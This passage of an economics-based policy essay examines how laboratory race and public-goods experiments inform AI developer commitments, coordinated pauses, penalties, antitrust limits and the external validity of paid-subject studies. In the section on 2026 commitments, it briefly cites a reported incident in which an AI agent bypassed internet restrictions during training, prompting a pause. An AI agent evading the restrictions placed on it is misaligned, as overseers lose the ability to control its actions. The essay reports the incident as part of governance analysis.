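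A developer could also bind itself without waiting for its rivals. The formal race model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which two states trade safety against speed, can be used to calculate the effect. Suppose the states know they are equally capable, decisiveness is 6 and enmity is 0.9. Both then choose 37% of full safety. If one irrevocably commits to 60%, the other's best reply rises to 51%, because it can now choose more safety and still expect to win. The chance of disaster falls from 63% to 46%. Even the state that bound itself is better off, as its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

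The commitment has to be irrevocable. Once the rival has moved to 51%, the committed state would do best by dropping back to about 45%. A rival that foresees this has less reason to slow down.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that devices that let firms commit themselves can improve welfare, but only in some environments. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. These firms would all gain from a credible way to stop together.

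No known experiment has tested whether a binding commitment by one AI developer slows its rivals. Subjects in the AI race experiment tended to choose Safe more often after a rival had done so. This is consistent with such an effect, but choosing Safe once doesn't commit a subject to choosing it again.

### The cost of punishing a rival

In the public goods game with four developers, each developer gains half a token for every token it keeps out of the pot. A fine of more than half a token per token withheld therefore makes full contribution its best choice. If the regulator catches only one offence in five, the fine has to exceed 2.5 tokens per token withheld.

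When rivals punish each other, whoever punishes gives something up, while everyone benefits if the offender improves, so each would prefer that someone else do it. In theory, selfish players in a game with a known final round never punish, so their threats deter nobody.

People in experiments do punish others, however, even at their own expense. Lippert and Tremewan note that players have often maintained cooperation this way. In their own experiment, rejecting a deal served the same purpose. Suppose one player pledges 12 units and the other only 6. The generous player would earn 13.5 from the deal and the other 19.5. By rejecting it, the generous player gives up 1.5 units to reduce the partner's earnings by 7.5. Only about 6% of all votes cost both the voter and the partner money in this way, but the prospect of rejection may have stopped many people from making a low pledge.

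Players can also misuse punishment. Lippert and Tremewan cite work by Herrmann and colleagues (2008) on "antisocial punishment", in which people punish those who cooperate. The Auckland rule discourages this, because the less generous player in the example would have to give up 7.5 units to take 1.5 from the other. Punishment among AI developers has no such safeguard, so a developer could accuse a careful competitor of misconduct just to slow it down.

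Groups can also decide on penalties together, which is closer to how an institution works. Lippert and Tremewan describe an experiment by le Sage and van der Heijden (2015) in which players saw everyone's contributions and then voted on whether people could keep what they had held back. This lessened the usual decline in contributions over time but did not raise them at the start. All of these results come from games with a common fund, where punishing someone costs money. They may not carry over to a race, where a player who punishes a rival may lose its place.

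### Punishment in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added penalties and rewards to the formal race model on which the AI race experiment is based. A Safe developer can slow an Unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to work with it, but loses some speed itself. Safe developers can also reward each other by sharing knowledge or staff.

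Whether punishment works depends on how much it slows each developer. Safe developers move at speed 1, and Unsafe ones move at 1.5 in this example. If punishment slows the offender by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, the offender's speed falls to 0.5 and the punisher's to 0.7, so the punisher wins. If it slows both by 1, the punisher stops and the offender still reaches the prize.

Effective punishment creates a different problem when the risk is low. The table shows what each developer earns per round from a prize of 10,000 in a race that takes two Safe developers 100 rounds. The figures come from the model's formulas and exclude the small income from each round.

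| Risk of disaster for an Unsafe winner | Both Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 67.5 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 |

If punishment makes both developers play Safe, each earns 20 more per round at 60% risk but 17.5 less at 10%. Han and colleagues call the second case over-regulation, because it suppresses risky innovation that would have left developers better off. They find that in several scenarios rewards encourage safe choices without this problem. But this comparison again leaves out harm to the public, which could justify punishing Unsafe play even at 10% risk.

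*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests letting developers choose whether they can be punished. Before the race, each says whether it will commit to playing Safe, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer commits and then plays Unsafe, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to commit goes unpunished, but rivals that were willing to commit also play Unsafe against it.

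Refusing therefore leads to a race between two Unsafe developers. At 60% risk, each developer earns 30 per round from racing, less than the 50 it would earn by committing. At 10% risk, racing earns each developer 67.5, so refusing is better. The regulator doesn't need to work out the risk, because developers have a reason to commit only when mutual safety earns them more than racing.

In simulations, refusing to commit and playing Unsafe was the most common strategy at low risk. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, most simulated players committed, kept their word and punished those who did not. Punishment remained essential. When punishing harmed the punisher too much, some players committed and then cheated. An institution that cut an offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 did better in the dilemma zone than one that cut it only to 1, the speed of a Safe rival.

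The proposal is attractive, but it depends on the simulated developers learning over a great many races which risks are worth taking. Real developers may get only one race, and if they underestimate the risk, they will refuse to commit when they should. The simulations also involve only two developers. If five developers had to agree and one refused, the rule as written would release the other four. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more developers but leave commitments among larger groups to future work. No known experiment with paid subjects has tested either the punishment or the commitment version of this race.

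### Pausing together

Developers might find it easier to agree on stopping after a specific event than on being careful in general. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
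3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. The developer secures the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only once the models meet a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, hire a single auditor who tests every developer's models and alerts the others, or pause because the law requires it. In an experiment, these would range from a non-binding pledge to a sanction that no developer can opt out of. Alaga and Schuett find the single auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept.

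Alaga and Schuett also point out several ways the scheme could go wrong. A developer that runs its own tests may design them so that its models pass. One that has fallen behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up. Nobody has settled what counts as failing, a threshold they call one of the most important parts of the scheme and one of the hardest to define.

### Agreement when nobody knows where the danger begins

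Experiments on collective risk, in which a whole group suffers if it misses a target, show how much a clear threshold matters. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced this kind of game, which a later study, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, describes in detail. Each member of a group of six had €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

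A fair share was €20, which left each person with €20 if the group succeeded. Members of a group that contributed nothing could expect to keep €36 each at 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Reaching the target was clearly worth the money only at 90% risk, and even then only about half of the groups reached it.

Those players could not make pledges. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) allowed pledges and varied what players knew about the danger. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €20 set aside and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought returned €0.05 to each member of the group, and every member lost €15 if the group bought too few.

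When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, a student who had agreed to buy 15 had good reason to do so, because skipping the five expensive ones would save €5 but cost the student €15.25 if everyone else kept to the agreement. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range cut the risk of losing €15 by only one percentage point. This uncertainty turned the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer.

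The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Groups avoided the loss in 18 of the 20 games with a known threshold. With an uncertain threshold, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups of ten pledged an average of 158 chips, slightly more than when everything was known, but bought only 77. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. All ten groups that knew the threshold but only the range of the loss, €10 to €20, avoided it.

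In a second experiment, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. No group avoided the loss with ranges of 30 or 20 chips, which were still too wide, but 40% of groups avoided it with a range of 10.

Hurlstone and colleagues asked whether a warning midway through the game could help groups reach a threshold they had been uncertain about at the start. They recruited 240 people in Western Australia for a version of the Milinski game with pledges, in which a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups learned in round 6 that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed.

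| Experiment | Group size and stakes | What players knew about the threshold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 90% risk | 6 people, €40 each | Exactly €120, no pledges | About half of groups |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 10 people, €31 each, €15 at risk | Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 groups |
| Same, uncertain loss | 10 people, €31 each, €10–20 at risk | Exactly 150 chips | 10 of 10 |
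| Same, uncertain threshold (two treatments) | 10 people, €31 each | 100 to 200 chips | Loss certain in 16 of 20, at least 80% likely in the rest |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 6 people, $40 each | Exactly $120 | 90% of groups |
| Same, no warning | 6 people, $40 each | $0 to $240 | 30% |
| Same, wide warning | 6 people, $40 each | $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 40% |
| Same, narrow warning | 6 people, $40 each | $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 70% |

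Success in the last four rows means contributing at least $120. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with ten groups per treatment, the difference in success rates (70% versus 30%) was not statistically significant. Only a fifth of the groups that received it contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe, which was just $22 per member. A late, precise warning seems to help, but it does not reliably make people pay for a margin of safety.

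None of these experiments was about AI, and their relevance depends on what the threshold represents. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe, and agreement collapsed in the treatments where the threshold was similarly uncertain. An evaluation can have an exact pass mark, but failing it does not in itself cause a disaster, so a developer that doubts the mark has little to fear from ignoring it. An exact mark would recreate the known-threshold game only if crossing it brought a definite loss, such as a large fine. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest something similar for climate treaties, citing the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol used to enforce limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

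The games are also more forgiving than an AI pause because generous players can make up for a selfish one by giving extra chips. If four developers pause but the fifth builds the dangerous model, the pause may achieve nothing. Even in the chip game, a group that aimed for exactly 150 had no margin for a shortfall, and both failures in that treatment happened because one person gave far less than they had pledged.

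### The promises of 2026

AI developers made, changed and abandoned several commitments in 2026. These events have no comparison group, so they don't show what the commitments achieved, but each has a rough counterpart in an experiment.

Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An experimenter could represent the change with two treatments, one in which a player's promise to stop is unconditional and one in which it lapses when a rival comes close. The race models suggest that the conditional promise would reassure rivals much less, particularly when the race is tight. But a player may be more willing to make it.

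In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026), he called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. A laboratory game could reproduce this sequence by having one player publicly agree to let an observer watch its moves before the other decides whether to follow. Altman's pledge is consistent with the conditional cooperation found in experiments, but also with a wish not to look careless. An experimenter could separate these motives by keeping some of the second players' decisions private.

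NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The closest experiment is Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge game. The accord resembles the version with review if the auditors' findings become known, and the version without review if they don't. Their result is a reason to judge the accord by what the companies later do rather than by how ambitious their plans sound.

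Companies have also paused on their own. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes a pause in September that followed an incident during training. This resembles the second step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme without the third, since one developer stopped after its own model misbehaved, with no agreement that the others would follow. An experiment could reproduce this by giving one player a private warning and letting it stop while the others carried on. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive implied that same month that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An experiment on joint pauses would therefore need to allow some players to stay out.

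### When cooperation becomes collusion

Competition law is a further obstacle to a joint pause. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output, and a joint pause is an agreement not to release products. Alaga and Schuett report concerns that a pausing contract would violate American and European law, but leave the question to specialists. They expect developers could avoid the problem by each signing a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Governments could also grant a limited exemption, as they have in other industries. A joint vote on when to resume work might also be legally risky, which is one reason to leave that decision to an auditor or regulator.

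The legal worry has a sound economic basis. If we relabel Safe as "high price" and Unsafe as "low price" in the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, the payoffs and the condition for lasting cooperation stay the same. Anything that helps the two developers notice and punish careless work, such as regular meetings or shared records, could also help them notice and punish price cuts.

A pause can be profitable whether or not the new models are dangerous. Suppose two developers each earn 6 a month from their current models, and releasing new ones would push prices down until each earned only 4. A three-month pause would then earn each of them an extra 6. This gives them a reason to set the danger threshold too low and resume too late, while customers keep paying the higher prices.

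Laboratory participants face no such law and can propose any deal the software allows. Experiments with free communication may therefore overstate how much rival companies could cooperate if they had to avoid certain topics. Most of these games also leave out customers, whom a deal between rivals could harm, so more cooperation always looks better. An experimenter who counted only Safe choices would record a cartel's unnecessary pause as a success.

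## Do paid subjects behave like the people and companies they stand for?

Paid subjects are not bound by competition law, and they differ from AI developers in other ways too. The 338 people in the AI race experiment each played a stranger online for a few pounds, whereas an AI developer is a company that knows who its rivals are and can lose its whole business. Such differences can distort how much subjects cooperate, whether a rule raises or lowers cooperation, or both. A comparison of two rules depends mainly on whether each one raises or lowers cooperation.

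Students can be a good guide to how much a change affects the public's choices, even when they choose differently from the public. *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014) describes an experiment by Huck and Müller (2012), who offered the same gambles to Dutch students and to a representative sample of the Dutch public. The public made a well-known pair of inconsistent choices about 15 percentage points more often than the students. Raising the imaginary prizes from at most €25 to millions of euros made these inconsistent choices more common by almost the same amount in both groups, 28 points among the public and 31 among the students.

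### Managers and students

Fréchette reviewed 13 experiments that compared students with professionals. He concludes that in nine of them the professionals responded to the incentives much as the students did. Where the two groups differed, the students more often came closer to the predictions of economic theory.

One of the 13 resembles the relationship between an AI developer and its regulator. Cooper and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers from the Chinese textile industry play firms dealing with a central planner. The planner gives tougher targets to firms that look productive, so a productive firm gains by producing less to hide its ability. A developer would have a similar reason to hide what its models can do if a regulator imposed stricter duties on more capable models. Managers and students behaved alike. At first, most firms ignored how the planner would react,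 but with experience more of the productive ones learned to hide their ability.

The managers played more strategically when the instructions referred to contracts and productive firms instead of using neutral terms, but the wording did not affect the students who played firms. An experimenter who recruits AI executives should therefore probably name the real-world setting in the instructions, because neutral wording could keep the executives from using skills they use at work.

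The oldest comparison in the review is relevant to disclosure. Fouraker and colleagues (1964) had students and General Electric sales staff bargain. In both groups, people who knew the other side's profits settled closer to an equal split, although bargaining over a fixed sum is very different from racing.

Levels of cooperation vary more across groups of subjects. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills sent more than students did. Japanese shrimp fishermen gave more than students to a common fund. Nurses played a public goods game in which the group got nothing unless contributions reached a threshold. Their contributions began far above the threshold and ended close to it, while students' began close to it and fell well below. In such a game, this difference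 can decide whether the group gets anything.

In all three cases the professionals cooperated more than the students, which suggests that experiments with students understate cooperation. But none of these games was a race, and people who choose nursing or fishing may differ from people who choose to run an AI company. No known experiment has compared AI executives with anyone else.

Experience can also mislead people. Burns (1985) had nine experienced wool buyers and nine students bid for identical lots at auction, and the students made much more money. Prices fell sharply during each session, but seven of the nine buyers said they had not noticed. Real wool varies in quality, so they were used to seeing prices move during a day. In another auction, professional bidders from the construction industry made the same mistake as students, winning with bids that were too optimistic to be profitable.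 According to later interviews, the construction business is organised in ways that limit the damage from this mistake. An AI executive's good judgement may likewise depend on colleagues and procedures that an experimenter leaves out.

Students also behave fairly similarly to other adults. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Snowberg and Yariv found that students are generally reliable subjects for broad insights into behaviour. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied cooperation by varying the payoffs of single-round games among university students and online workers. In both groups, people cooperated less as the temptation to defect rose and more as the gain from mutual cooperation rose. By the paper's measures, the game between developers A and B, where the payoffs are 9,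 6, 3 and 1, would have a temptation of (9−6)/9, or 33%, and a gain from mutual cooperation of (6−3)/6, or 50%.

In another experiment, online workers played only one game each. The gain from cooperating still mattered, but the effect of temptation was no longer significant. The effect of temptation therefore seems to have depended more on whether participants could compare several games than on who they were. An AI developer sees one race, which is closer to the single-game design.

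### Leaders and the public

The people who run AI developers may have more in common with politicians than with students, since both lead organisations and answer to outsiders. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) confirm in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that the effects differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 comparisons, or 12%, after a correction for the number of tests.

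Similar reactions among elites and the public are less reassuring than they look, because the two groups will also appear to react alike when an experimental treatment affects neither. After removing unsuitable cases and merging similar ones, Guntermann and Lenz found only 28 treatments that clearly affected the public. Elites reacted differently to 12 of these (43%). Of the 30 treatments that clearly affected elites, the public reacted differently to 19 (63%).

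These higher figures probably overstate the gap. Many of the elite samples were small, and an effect is significant in a small sample only if it is large or if chance has exaggerated it, and exaggerated effects tend to differ from those in the public. The tests also compare the sizes of effects, so a message that raised support by 20 points among the public and by 5 among politicians could count as a difference even though support rose in both groups. Still, 28 usable treatments are far weaker support for replacing leaders with ordinary people in experiments than 162 would be.

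Recruiting people who resemble leaders in age, sex and education may help. Kertzer also compared the opinions of American foreign policy leaders and the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many gaps in attitudes to such differences rather than to expertise. However, leaders' answers could correlate highly with the public's and still differ in level, for example if leaders were ten points more cautious on every question.

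Leaders also don't seem to be more public-spirited than other people. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, the political scientist Curtis Bram found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. These experiments were about elections, but if executives react the same way, the developers in the closest race, or those most afraid of a rival's success, would be the least willing to give up an advantage.

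### Does more money change behaviour?

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves its Nash equilibria unchanged for players who care only about their average earnings. Real people could still behave differently when the stakes are higher, since someone who would give up £1 to be fair might not give up £10,000.

*Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* (Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, 2006) tested a fivefold increase in stakes on 120 high school students in Cape Town. The students played one round of the public goods game described earlier in groups of four, with the same return per token. They then played another round in new groups, where they could pay 1 token to take 3 away from another member. They earned an average of about $11 in the low-stakes version and $55 in the high-stakes version, for a little over two hours.

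| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed, no punishment | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| Share of tokens contributed, with punishment | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| Students who punished someone | 25% | 17% |

None of these differences is significant. With 60 students at each level, the experiment could have missed a change of several points, but there is no sign that contributions collapse when much more money is at stake. Higher pay did speed up learning in the Chinese planning game. Students paid five times as much began hiding their firms' productivity sooner, but by the end they played no differently from the others.

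Television companies can afford larger prizes. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 574 finalists on the British game show *Golden Balls*, who played for an average jackpot of £13,416. In each final, two players each chose to split or steal the jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

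Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split. The rate was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and about 45% for larger ones, with no clear further decline above £1,500. Many people cooperated even though splitting an average jackpot meant giving up about £3,000 on average (0.45 × £13,416 ÷ 2) if they thought the other finalist had a 45% chance of splitting. Students did not behave noticeably differently from other contestants of the same age and education, but they made up only 9% of the finalists.

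Cooperating was less risky on the game show than in an AI race. A finalist who expected the other to steal would get nothing either way, and so could look generous on television without losing any money. A Safe developer facing an Unsafe rival usually does worse than it would by choosing Unsafe too. Finalists also talked before they chose. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of how often companies would cooperate.

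Whether a sum seems large also depends on what people compare it with. In the early episodes, doubling the highest jackpot that finalists could have played for raised cooperation by more than 12 points, even when the actual jackpot was the same. Van den Assem and colleagues call sums of hundreds of pounds "big peanuts" because they look trivial beside tens of thousands. Later contestants, who could have watched more of the show, were less sensitive to this comparison. A fine of several million dollars might look small to a developer that expects to earn billions, so an experimenter testing such a fine should keep the same ratio of fine to prize.

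People also care about fairness when the stakes are large. *Standing United or Falling Divided?* (van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) examined another game show, in which three contestants bargained over unequal shares of a large sum. Those who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed and received more, and were less likely to make concessions. A developer that has spent heavily on safety might likewise resist a deal that treats it the same as a careless rival, although no one has tested this with companies.

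A fall in the level of cooperation matters most when a rule needs everyone to join. Suppose four developers decide independently whether to join a pause. If each has a 73% chance of joining, all four join 28% of the time. If that chance falls to 45%, all four join only 4% of the time. An experiment with small stakes could correctly find that a rule makes people more willing to pause and still greatly overstate how often everyone would pause.

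### Losses that no experimenter can impose

An experimenter can give subjects more to win but can't bankrupt them. Suppose an Unsafe choice gains a developer 100 with a probability of 90% and loses it K otherwise. The choice is profitable on average as long as K is below 900. A subject who can lose only the bonus from the game never faces a loss nine times the possible gain. Barrett and Dannenberg reduced this problem by giving students a separate fund that they could lose, but the students had only received that money that day.

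Rare disasters are even harder to reproduce. If each race has a one in a thousand chance of ending in disaster, there is an 82% chance that 200 races will pass without one. The experimenter would then learn only how people react to the probability stated in the instructions. Experiments therefore use high probabilities, as the AI race experiment did. But people may treat a 60% chance of losing a bonus and a tiny chance of killing strangers as different kinds of decision, even if the average losses could be made equal.

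Fear of ruin should make real developers more careful than paid subjects, if those in charge believe in the danger and would share the loss. But shareholders can generally lose only what they invested, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Capping subjects' losses is therefore partly realistic. Nobody knows whether executives' fear of a disaster outweighs their ability to leave most of the harm to others, so experiments could overstate or understate how careful developers would be.

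### When a company makes the decision

Companies decide through groups, and groups tend to be more competitive than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) reviews experiments on this difference. Members of a group can support one another in a selfish choice, and they may trust another group less than they would another person. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews economic experiments and concludes that groups reason more carefully than individuals and behave more like the selfish, calculating players of economic theory.

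In a single-round dilemma, both findings suggest that individual subjects cooperate more than companies would. In a repeated game, careful reasoning could instead lead groups to cooperate more. In the earlier repeated game between developers A and B, conditional cooperation had the higher expected payoff if the rival was at least 18% likely to do the same. A group might work this out when a hurried individual would not. But a suspicious group might put the chance at 10% and play Unsafe. It is therefore unclear whether groups would cooperate more or less than individuals over a long race.

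Three students discussing a choice differ from a company because they usually share the same payoff, whereas people in a company have different powers and interests. The effects described below are based on informed reasoning, not experimental results.

| Missing from the experiment | Could make a developer more careful | Could make it less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Blocks a release or replaces the chief executive | Demands speed after a rival's launch |
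| Investors | Own shares in several rivals and dislike a costly race | Back one developer and want it to win |
| Staff who can leave | Refuse unsafe work or reveal it | Take ideas to a rival and shorten the lead |
| Lawyers | Warn of liability and make agreements enforceable | Advise against admitting an incident |

Executives' pay can make a company more reckless than its owners would like. Suppose a cautious plan makes the company worth 110 for certain, while a hasty one makes it worth 200 or nothing with equal chances, an average of only 100. A chief executive who receives a tenth of any value above 100 earns 1 from the cautious plan but an average of 5 from the hasty one. Paid subjects normally keep all their gains and bear all their losses within the game, so they lack this motive to gamble. An experimenter could add it by changing how subjects earn their bonus.

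An incident is harder to keep secret when more employees know about it. If 20 employees know and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the probability that it comes out is 33%. With 30 employees, the probability is 45%. In the earlier numerical example on incident reporting, telling a rival became worthwhile when the chance of discovery exceeded 44%, so ten more employees knowing could change the decision. A subject who plays alone can hide an incident unless the software exposes it. Experiments with individuals may therefore understate how often companies would report voluntarily, although a company's lawyers could discourage reporting.

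### Strangers, and rivals with a history

Subjects in the AI race experiment faced one anonymous rival for about 20 minutes. AI developers know who their rivals are, have years of shared history, and usually expect to deal with one another again. That expectation should favour cooperation, as in the repeated game, but less so if one developer could soon win so decisively that the others no longer matter. A long relationship could then support cooperation early in the race but not near its end.

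Past conflict can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. On *Golden Balls*, contestants voted to remove players before the final. Finalists were about 21 percentage points less likely to split the prize with someone who had voted against them, though only 28 people were in this position, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Contestants did not retaliate in the same way against opponents who had lied about the prizes they held. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that people accepted lying as a form of bluffing but saw a vote as a personal attack. If executives react similarly, a lawsuit against a rival could do more lasting damage to cooperation than an exaggerated claim about a new model.

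Finalists on the show who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so than other finalists, but hearing a promise made their opponents no more likely to split. Companies with public records might make better use of promises, since each can check whether the others have kept earlier ones. A pledge would then be more useful from a reliable developer and almost worthless from an unreliable one. Whether reputation raises or lowers cooperation therefore depends on what the companies have already done.

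An experimenter also averages over many groups, while the industry has only one set of leading companies. If 10% of players never cooperate, about 41% of randomly formed groups of five will contain at least one of them. An experiment can show how a rule works across all those groups, but the industry is a single group that either contains such a company or doesn't. Matching subjects for age and education would not solve this problem.

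### The dispute over external validity

The economists Steven Levitt and John List are the best-known critics of applying laboratory results to the outside world. According to a summary by van den Assem and colleagues, they object that subjects are often student volunteers, face unfamiliar tasks, cannot ask friends or experts for advice, and know that researchers will examine their behaviour in detail. Payments are also usually small.

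Laboratory subjects know they are being watched, and most studies, though not all, find that people act more generously under observation. Experiments may therefore overstate how carefully people behave when nobody is looking. Journalists and regulators watch AI developers too, so this bias should be smaller for public decisions, such as signing a pledge, than for hidden ones, such as shortening a safety test.

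Falk and Heckman (2009) replied in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences* that field data are not automatically more general. Every field setting has its own people, stakes and customs, and a result from one may not hold in another. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog similarly argues that external validity is equally a problem for field trials. For example, the subjects of the spam ranking trial were real companies, but a laboratory race is in one respect closer to the AI industry than that trial was.

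In *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015), Camerer argued that experimenters mostly look for general principles, and that laboratory and field results usually agree when researchers match the two settings closely. Close matches exist for simple auctions and markets, but his findings are less encouraging for AI developers, because the features that are hardest to reproduce in a laboratory, such as the risk of ruin and corporate politics, could affect how much care developers take.

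In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) found only a weak link between how people behave in games about sharing and cooperation and how the same people behave in the field. Someone who gives generously in a game may not be especially helpful outside it. This is a good reason not to use such a game to predict which chief executive will keep a promise.

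A rule that works in a game may also work elsewhere, even if the game does not predict which people will cooperate there. Suppose that 40 of 100 people cooperate in a game without a reporting rule and 60 do with it, and that at work the same rule raises the number from 10 to 25. If the people who cooperate in the game are no more likely than the others to cooperate at work, the game cannot identify cooperative people, but it still correctly shows that the rule helps. Levitt and List's objections apply most strongly to the levels of cooperation in this example, while Fréchette found that it is extremely rare for subject pools to differ in the direction of an effect.

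How closely paid subjects resemble companies matters more for some rules than for others. A large, certain fine makes carelessness less profitable, so it should deter anyone who wants money, whether a student or a company. An unenforced pledge relies on shame, trust or a wish to return a favour, and those motives may be much weaker in a boardroom than between two strangers in an experiment. Laboratory results on fines are therefore more likely to carry over to AI developers than results on promises, provided that the experiment's fine and chance of detection are roughly realistic.

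## Have laboratory tests of rules predicted what industries did?

Governments have sometimes tested a rule on paid subjects before deciding whether to impose it on an industry. Comparing the laboratory result with what companies later did is rarely possible, because governments often drop the rule, change it, or introduce it while other things are changing too. Auction experiments have the closest connection to rules that governments went on to use. Experiments on disclosure among rivals, which most resemble proposals for AI developers, have a much weaker record.

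### Making barge companies publish their prices

In the 1970s, American railways lobbied the federal government to make barge operators publish their rates. Barge companies negotiated privately with each customer, and the railways claimed that large operators were secretly underselling small ones. The proposed rule would have required operators to file any rate change with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the transport regulator, at least fifteen days before it took effect. The railways said the rule would make the industry more competitive and help small barge owners. Plott (1986) recalls in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that a senior official doubted these claims but had no evidence against them, so he commissioned an experiment.

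Hong and Plott (1982), in *Rate Filing Policies for Inland Water Transportation*, modelled the barge industry on a stretch of the Mississippi where the main cargo was dry bulk such as grain. About fifteen grain shippers of similar size and 25 to 35 larger barge companies operated there. Hong and Plott scaled this industry down, using engineering estimates of costs and their best guesses about how supply and demand responded to price. Each trading period represented two weeks. In two sessions, buyers and sellers sat in separate rooms and negotiated by telephone, much as in the real industry. In two others, they traded at posted prices, under rules similar to the commission's filing procedure.

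Posting raised prices, reduced trading volume and lowered efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieve. Small sellers also earned less. These results were the opposite of what the railways had predicted.

An example with invented numbers shows why making prices public can raise them. A barge company has costs of 6 per load and four customers who each pay 10, so its profit is 16. It could win a fifth customer by charging 8. If it makes that offer privately, its profit rises to 18. If it has to post one price for everyone, all five customers pay 8 and its profit falls to 10, so it doesn't offer the discount.

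The official privately challenged the railways to explain the results. Their lobbying died down and the government never adopted the rule. The experiment therefore influenced a decision, but nobody can check its prediction. It also had only two sessions of each kind, which is little evidence for a national policy. The Civil Aeronautics Board nevertheless relied on this study and an earlier one when it stopped requiring air freight forwarders to post their rates. Plott does not report what happened to air freight prices afterwards.

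The barge experiment is the closest precedent for compute disclosure by AI developers, because it tested a duty to reveal commercial information to rivals. Weaker competition is bad for grain shippers, but it might be good for the public if it made AI developers race less. However, a carrier must charge the rate it files, whereas a developer that discloses its compute can still buy more chips the next day. The experiment would be more relevant to a rule requiring developers to file the size of each training run fifteen days ahead and then keep to it.

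### When Congress made the railways disclose

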